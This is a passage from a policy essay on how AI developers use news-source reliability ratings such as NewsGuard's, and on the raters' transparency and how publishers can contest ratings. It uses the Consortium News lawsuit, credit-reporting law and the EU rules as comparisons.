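Another proposal is to have several certifiers and let each user choose. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford have argued for "middleware", independent services that would filter a platform's content according to each user's preferences. Similarly, on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, independent groups label posts and accounts, and users decide which groups to follow and whether a label should hide a post or just add a warning. A chatbot could also let each user choose a certifier, such as NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, a church or a trade union, or choose not to use one.

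Most people never change a setting, so the developer has to choose a default rater for them. If 10 percent of a billion users chose their own, the developer would still be choosing for the other 900 million. It could ask everyone at the start, but most people would probably pick the first name they recognised. Offering a choice still helps users who care about it, and lets a publisher that one rater has treated badly reach readers who chose another, but the developer still has to defend the default.

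People may also choose raters that confirm their views. Research the Oversight Board reviewed found that contributors on X tend to write notes on the other side's posts and rate notes by their own side as helpful. A rater that gave high marks to everything its customers already read could be very successful. But adults are free to buy partisan newspapers, and they should probably be free to use a partisan filter if they know it is partisan. The risk is greater in a chatbot, where users may forget that they chose the rater and take the answers as neutral. The chatbot could reduce this risk by naming the rater beside the answer and mentioning when other raters disagree about an important source.

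Averaging the raters would avoid having to choose among them, but an average can hide disagreement. Common Dreams, which got 0.75, 0.60 and 0.03 from three sets of raters, would average 0.46 and look like a site everyone considers mediocre. As with the merged scores that researchers use, averaging also can't remove errors that the raters share. Suppose each rater has an independent error with a standard deviation of 12 points and a shared one of 8. Averaging five raters would cut the total error from about 14 points to 10, but even a thousand raters couldn't get it below 8.

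A developer could instead exclude a site only if every rater fails it. The Courier would stay in, since it would score highly under Media Bias/Fact Check's formula even though it would fail NewsGuard's. Some bad sites would stay in too. If each of three raters catches 90 percent of bad sites and their mistakes are independent, all three would fail only 73 percent of them. A propagandist would also need only one friendly rater, and the Russian-backed network of fact-checkers would supply one, so somebody has to decide which raters count.

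### What agreement across the aisle is worth

Agreement between people who usually disagree is decent evidence of accuracy, because each side is good at noticing the other's mistakes. Suppose half of X's proposed notes criticising Republican senators are accurate. Democrats approve 90 percent of the accurate ones and 60 percent of the inaccurate ones, while Republicans approve 40 percent and 5 percent. Of the notes that Democrats approve, 60 percent are accurate. If the two sides judge independently, 92 percent of the notes that both approve are accurate. But by requiring approval from both sides, X would leave 64 percent of the accurate notes unpublished.

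The calculation depends on the two sides making different mistakes. If Democrats and Republicans believe the same medical myth, both may approve a note that repeats it, and their agreement is weak evidence that the note is accurate. An anti-war outlet such as Consortium News could reasonably worry about this whenever both parties support a war.

Agreement between the two camps also helps with legitimacy. Someone who would never accept the judgement of NewsGuard's analysts, or of a panel of political opponents, has less reason to complain when people on their own side supported it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Agreement does little for people outside the two camps, such as users in other countries or a minority whose differences the model's single axis doesn't capture. The publisher also still needs a way to contest a mistake that both sides made.

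Community Notes can leave a post without a note when the sides disagree, but an AI system that draws on news sources has to give Fox News and MSNBC some weight even when their reliability is disputed. Cross-party agreement could justify excluding sites that nearly everyone rejects, such as those that invent their stories. For disputed outlets, the developer has to choose the weights without that agreement.

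## Transparency and contestability: what the rated and the public are owed

A developer that has to weight disputed outlets will sometimes get the weights wrong. The publishers and readers harmed by the mistake can object only if they can find out who made the judgement and on what evidence. Objecting is also pointless unless someone is obliged to respond.

### What there is to disclose

A rater can be open about its rules but secretive about its mistakes, so transparency has to cover several kinds of information. For the rater, these are its rules and the points attached to them, the evidence behind each mark it gives a particular site, who pays it, what interests its owners and advisers have, and which ratings it got wrong. Transparency also covers which ratings an AI system applies, where, and with what effect, which usually only the AI developer can disclose.

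NewsGuard explains its criteria and reasons well. Its "Nutrition Label" for each site gives the result on every criterion, examples, the publisher's comments, past ratings, and the names of the writer and editors. The company also names its investors. Critics have used this openness. *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* (Lauria, 2025) pointed out that the company's advisers included a former director of the CIA and a former secretary general of NATO, a fair point about a firm that judges reporting on wars. NewsGuard replies that its advisory board never took part in ratings and no longer exists.

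NewsGuard discloses less about its errors. It notes each change at the bottom of the relevant label, so readers have to open the labels one by one to find out how often it has been wrong. Full Fact's *Corrections Log* is a better model. The British fact-checker lists its corrections by date, including one in October 2024 to the name of the British Geological Survey in two articles. A rater's log would also need to separate changes made because a site improved from corrections of the rater's own errors. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 sites that improved, but doesn't appear to publish a count of its own errors.

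| | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Nine, with points | A weighted formula | Mentions "trustworthiness indicators" but not their weights |
| Reasons for each rating | Detailed label, for subscribers and the rated site | Free review page | None for individual sites |
| Funding | Investors named, most customers not | Owner named, income from advertising and donations | Pays for its own ranking |
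| Errors | Notes on labels, complaints on a public page | A page of changes and corrections | Counts its interventions, not its mistakes |
| Use in AI | Client list secret | Can't track everyone who uses its data | Confirmed a NewsGuard licence, not how much the scores counted |

The bottom row is the weakest. NewsGuard lists AI companies among its licensees without naming them, and The Blaze's *NewsGuard sells misinformation detection tool to Microsoft* quotes Skibinski as saying "we don't comment on the specifics of our agreements with our licensees". Most developers are silent too, so a publisher can know its exact score without knowing whether any chatbot uses it.

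### Objections to openness

Publishers can study published criteria and do the minimum needed to pass. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed something to get a higher score. Nieman Lab described an early batch of these changes less favorably, writing that the sites had "tweaked their online presence". Still, when a newspaper names its owner to gain 7.5 points, its readers learn who owns it.

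The objection that sites will game published criteria is stronger for criteria a site can meet without becoming more honest. Even then, secrecy offers little protection, because a determined propagandist can run several sites and work out the rules by experiment. It also puts small honest papers at a disadvantage, since they can't do the same. Making the criteria harder to game works better than hiding them. For example, NewsGuard may fail a site on corrections if the site corrects errors only because NewsGuard found them. Secrecy makes more sense for technical signals that expose covert networks, such as shared servers.

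NewsGuard needs revenue to pay its analysts, and advertisers and developers would have little reason to pay for its data if all of it were free. But customers mainly buy the whole database in machine-readable form, so NewsGuard could keep selling that while letting anyone look up a single site's rating, and the reasons for it, for free. At present, a reader who wants to see why a local paper failed needs a $4.95 monthly subscription or access through a library or school.

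NewsGuard has a more serious reason for keeping its customers' names secret. In its complaint against the FTC, it argued that officials wanted the names so they could put pressure on the customers too. Microsoft's experience suggests that this fear is reasonable. A rater should be able to refuse a government's demand for its subscriber list. But a chatbot developer's choice of rating affects people who had no say in it, and the developer can tell them which rating its product uses without anyone handing over a list.

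Disclosure might still lead developers to drop outside ratings and rely on their own models' judgement, which is even harder to inspect. A disclosure rule would have to cover in-house filters as well, because one that covered only outside ratings would reward developers for making that switch.

Most users won't read disclosures, and the finding that people click on the sources in Google's AI summaries 1 percent of the time supports this. But a few attentive readers can find flaws in published rules, as researchers did when they spotted the uneven bands in Media Bias/Fact Check's scheme. For everyone else, a notice has to be in the answer itself and short enough to read in passing.

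### Labelling origin instead of scoring reliability

A developer could avoid some arguments about reliability by telling users where information comes from. FDD, a Washington think tank, proposed a label for answers that rely heavily on adversarial states' media. It told the FTC in July 2026 that leaving out this disclosure can mislead customers in a way consumer law forbids. It compares the label to the FTC's endorsement rules, which require people who recommend a product to disclose any hidden connection to the seller.

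FDD also wants developers that advertise accuracy to keep records of their major data sources, so they can support the claim if anyone challenges it. It cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned a dataset. AI systems then drew false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation only 6 percent of the time. Developers therefore can't count on a model to detect bad data.

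A label for answers that rely "heavily" on state-controlled outlets needs a definition of "heavily." In retrieval, a developer could show the label when, say, at least half the passages behind an answer come from such outlets. Answers from the model's training are much harder to label, since nobody can reliably trace them to particular documents. A label based on a site's owner would also miss state material that commercial sites reprint.

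Labels of origin also don't address most of the reliability problem. They would not warn users about Natural News, which no government owns, and they would attach the same label to a state broadcaster's accurate weather report and its war propaganda. They work best as a supplement to ratings, covering government ownership, the one fact about a publisher that is both important and fairly easy to check.

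The European Union's AI Act has a broader but less precise requirement. Companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the official template, from July 2025, they list the most heavily used web domains, which for a large company means the top 10 percent by amount of text collected. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

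A summary like this can show that a state news site was a large source of text, but it won't help a small newspaper much. A newspaper missing from the list may have been excluded for its rating, or it may have published too little to reach the top 10 percent. The template also doesn't require developers to disclose the weight they gave each site, so a publisher on the list can't tell whether its text counted fully or at a tenth of the normal rate.

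### Ways to challenge a rating

Contestability is easiest to picture as a ladder, with each step further from the person who made the original judgement:

1. **Comment:** the publisher sees the likely failures and replies before the rating appears.
2. **Correction:** the rater looks again and changes what it got wrong.
3. **Appeal:** somebody who didn't make or approve the rating reviews it.
4. **Outside dispute body:** people the rater doesn't employ hear both sides.
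5. **Court:** a judge applies the law.

NewsGuard offers comment as a matter of practice and prints the site's reply in the label.

NewsGuard also corrects its ratings, sometimes substantially. Walker (2019), in *‘We were wrong’*, reported that NewsGuard had first failed the Daily Mail's website on six criteria. It later admitted that it had relied too much on complaints to Britain's press regulator, and withdrew its findings on false content and deceptive headlines. It reversed a third finding after the site published more about its editorial leadership. It kept its finding on opinion because the site didn't disclose its conservative orientation. Under NewsGuard's current point values, these changes would have raised the score from 27.5 to 64.5, above the threshold of 60.

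NewsGuard deserves credit for admitting a mistake, but the episode reflects less well on its first rating. The Mail had executives who could argue its case, and its rating had made the news. A weekly paper with three staff would find it harder to get that kind of attention.

NewsGuard offers no real appeal against its ratings, because the people who hear an objection have already approved the rating. Its two chief executives review every label before publication, and the company's leaders also answer complaints. NewsGuard does publish complaints and link to them from the label, which is more than many raters do, though its answers can be brief. In *Response to NewsGuard’s rating of NewsBreak.com*, Jin (2024), general counsel of the news app NewsBreak, objected to its score of 12.5 points. Jin argued that NewsGuard had relied on statements by a former employee, had picked out three old articles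 and a video from a service that carries over 100,000 items a day, and had treated a platform as a publisher.

The last point could decide the case, since NewsGuard doesn't score platforms that mainly host unvetted user posts. NewsBreak may not qualify for this exemption, because a site must also tell readers clearly that the posts are unvetted. But the editors' published response was only "We believe all of these issues are addressed in the Nutrition Label." Reading the label requires a subscription, so non-subscribers can see the complaint but not the answer.

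Other certifiers offer about the same recourse. Under Science Feedback's *Corrections policy*, the editorial team handles requests and the director handles major concerns. In Meta's program, users appealed to the fact-checker that had issued the verdict. Review by the director is a partial appeal if the director wasn't involved in the original decision, but the organisation is still judging itself.

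### Consortium News v. NewsGuard

Consortium News commented before NewsGuard published its rating, and its next step was to go to court. NewsGuard wrote to the site in March 2022 to ask about its ownership, its handling of corrections and "its publication of false content". The editors objected that the company had already made up its mind, and the analyst apologised for the wording. The site then sent a 7,500-word defence of its reporting that the United States had backed a coup in Ukraine in 2014 and that neo-Nazi groups had influence there. In August, NewsGuard published a score of 47.5.

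The site failed three criteria, on false content, responsible reporting and corrections. Failing the first can lead to failing the second, so up to 40 points could depend on a handful of disputed claims. If the site had won the dispute over all of those claims, it would have scored 87.5.

NewsGuard had good grounds for some of its findings. One article stated as fact that Ukraine had "overtly genocidal policies" towards Russian minorities, and NewsGuard noted that the International Criminal Court, the UN human rights office and Europe's main security organisation had found no evidence of genocide. The dispute over the coup is harder because the choice between "coup" and "revolution" is partly a matter of interpretation. An independent reviewer could have ruled on whether the evidence showed that American officials organised the president's removal, and told NewsGuard to leave the choice of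 word alone.

Lauria, the site's editor, also complained that NewsGuard had put a warning on all of the site's roughly 25,000 articles after reviewing six. He calculated that a sample that small has a margin of error of 40 percentage points. That is correct for six articles drawn at random, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) is about 0.40. But NewsGuard was instead looking for false claims on important subjects, which can prove that a site publishes falsehoods without showing how common they are. Since the criterion concerns false content "at a significant level", the label ought to include how many articles the analysts read and how they chose them.

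The nonprofit that publishes the site sued in 2023 and asked for $13.6 million in punitive damages. It later added the US government as a defendant, arguing that the Pentagon's contract with NewsGuard made the rating a form of state censorship. In March 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case with prejudice, so the nonprofit can't file it again, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard*.

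Failla found that the complaint didn't sufficiently allege that the government had controlled NewsGuard's decisions. She treated the disputed statements as opinions, and added that the plaintiff hadn't plausibly alleged that they were false. Even if they had been statements of fact, the complaint didn't show that NewsGuard knew they were false or seriously doubted their truth. American law calls this "actual malice" and requires public figures to prove it. Consortium News then paid $65,000 for NewsGuard's legal fees.

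Defamation law can therefore help a publisher if a rater invents a fact, for instance by reporting a fraud conviction that an editor doesn't have. It can't make a rater weigh the evidence differently or give corrections fewer points. It also tends to protect opinions better when the speaker discloses the facts behind them, which gives raters a useful incentive to publish their reasons. But a lawsuit doesn't help a publisher that has a weak rating and can't prove the rater lied.

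### Credit files and platform decisions

American credit law provides steps between complaining to the rater and suing it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get the file free and dispute an entry, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it can't verify. An applicant who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file and ask the agency to notify lenders that received the report in the previous six months.

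In a study of about 1,000 consumers that the FTC published in 2013, one in four found a credit report error that might affect their credit score. Four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report. For 5 percent of consumers, the errors were serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

The right to dispute is only as good as the investigation that follows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2022 that the three big credit agencies had given relief in fewer than 2 percent of the complaints it examined for 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019. The agencies said that many complaints came from credit-repair companies. That may explain some of the drop, but credit files can't have improved so much in two years. A source rater's reversal rate would need the same suspicion, because a low rate can mean that the ratings are accurate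 or that the rater ignores complaints.

Consumers can dispute the entries in their credit files, but not the formula that turns those entries into a score. A similar rule would suit source ratings. A publisher could dispute whether it had printed a correction last year, but not whether corrections deserve 12.5 points. If the rater couldn't document a failure, the publisher would get the points back. Just as a lender must name the credit agency whose report it used to deny a loan, an AI developer would have to name the rating that led it to exclude a site.

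Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform has deleted or demoted can take the case to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body should normally decide within 90 days and charges the user little or nothing, but its decisions don't bind the platform. The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

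The figure means that outsiders who reviewed a decision often disagreed with the first judge. It doesn't mean that half of all moderation is wrong, because people mostly appeal when they expect to win. The funding is flawed because the user chooses the body and the platform pays most of the cost, so a body that often sides with users will attract more cases. Assigning cases at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would remove that incentive.

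None of these bodies handles ratings, and the rule covers online platforms but not search engines, so a newspaper that had vanished from an AI search tool probably couldn't take its case to one of them. Raters and developers could set up their own panel to decide questions of fact and procedure, such as whether an article contains the claim that the label attributes to it. The panel would not rule on the criteria themselves. At $1,000 a hearing, the legal fees Consortium News paid would cover 65 hearings.

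### When the rating changes and the model doesn't

Winning an appeal helps a publisher only if the new rating reaches the systems that used the old one. The Larch Valley Gazette, another invented paper, reports accurately, writes fair headlines and labels its advertising, which earns it 57.5 points. It fails the other criteria, including the one on corrections. Then a new editor adopts a corrections policy and the paper starts to follow it.

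The Gazette gets no points for the policy alone. It gains 12.5 points, bringing its score to 70, once NewsGuard has seen enough published corrections. NewsGuard says it reviews a site immediately when its practices change and otherwise aims to do so once a year. With about 50 analysts and 12,765 websites, each analyst would have to review about 255 sites a year, or roughly one every working day. The regular review may therefore not be very thorough, so the Gazette would do better to write to NewsGuard about the change than to wait.

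For **retrieval**, NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies as a continuously updated stream. A developer that excludes sites rated below 60 and reads the stream every day could use the Gazette's stories the next morning. If the developer instead downloads a copy every three months, the paper waits six weeks on average. Inclusion can also bring in money, because NewsGuard's own chatbot, which has the same cut-off, links to and pays the publishers it uses.

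**Training text** is much slower. If a developer left the Gazette out when it collected text for a model, changing the list does nothing to that model. The paper has to wait for the next one, and then for users to move to it. The total delay is

time until the rater reviews the site + time until the developer updates its list + time until a new model replaces the old one

With invented but plausible figures of one, two and nine months, the Gazette waits a year for a correction that everybody accepts. The developer can partly make up for the delay by retrieving the paper's current stories.

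A site's rating covers everything it has ever published, so the Gazette's score of 70 makes its whole archive look better, including stories from the years when it corrected nothing. A developer that trains on old articles would ideally use the rating in force when each one appeared. But NewsGuard has existed only since 2018, so most of an old newspaper's archive has no such rating.

**Graded answers** are the hardest to repair. If graders marked down answers that relied on sites rated below 60, the model may have learned to avoid the Gazette. The developer would have to grade new answers with current ratings, train the model further, and test whether it still avoided the Gazette.

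**Evaluation** can preserve an old score for years, because researchers need a fixed file so that others can repeat their work. DeVerna and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings from March 2025 in a paper that appeared that November. Angermaier and colleagues used a copy from September 2024 in a paper dated October 2026. Both choices were sensible because the ratings matched the period of the systems or tweets under study. An old file becomes a problem when somebody turns it into a standing benchmark. A chatbot that cites the Gazette in 2027 would lose marks for using a source the old file rates unreliable, and its developer would have a reason to exclude the Gazette.

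Angermaier and colleagues note that NewsGuard's ratings are stable over time, so old rating files are probably fine for calculating most averages. If 2 percent of sites crossed the cut-off each year, a two-year-old file would misclassify about 4 percent of them. A researcher can accept that error rate, but each of those sites would be misclassified every time someone used the file.

An outdated rating is more dangerous when it is too favorable. If a hoaxer bought the Gazette, its score could drop within days and retrieval systems could then exclude it immediately, but a model trained earlier would keep treating it as an honest local paper. Developers therefore have their own reason to apply ratings in retrieval wherever they can, and to use them in training only when retrieval isn't enough.

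### A short specification

Raters and developers could write most of the following duties into their licence contracts without waiting for a law. Each duty addresses a failure or gap in how sources have been rated so far.

| Who | Duty | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Let anyone look up a site's score and the reasons for it, free | The Global Disinformation Index kept its exclusion list confidential |
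| Certifier | State how many articles the analysts read and how they chose them | NewsGuard's label for Consortium News rested on six articles out of about 25,000 |
| Certifier | Answer complaints with reasons within 30 days, through someone who didn't approve the rating | NewsBreak's detailed complaint got one sentence from the editors |
| Certifier | Accept an outside panel's findings of fact | Consortium News could only sue, and the court didn't decide whether the rating was fair |
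| Certifier | Log every changed rating and whether the site had improved or the rater had erred | The Daily Mail's higher score was a mixture of both |
| Certifier | Send corrections to every licensee, with dates | A developer's old copy can keep a site out after the rater has changed its mind |
| Developer | Name the ratings and in-house filters it uses, where they apply, and any cut-off | Microsoft confirmed using the ratings in search, while Skibinski later said AI companies had bought only the exclusion of state media |
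| Developer | Tell a publisher, on request, whether a filter excludes it | A site that a filter removes gets no citation, so neither it nor the user can tell |
| Developer | Update ratings in retrieval at least weekly, and publish the date of any used in training or tests | Trained models and frozen benchmarks keep old scores |
| Developer | Show in the answer itself when it relies heavily on state-controlled outlets | Models repeat state media, and hardly anyone clicks through to the sources |
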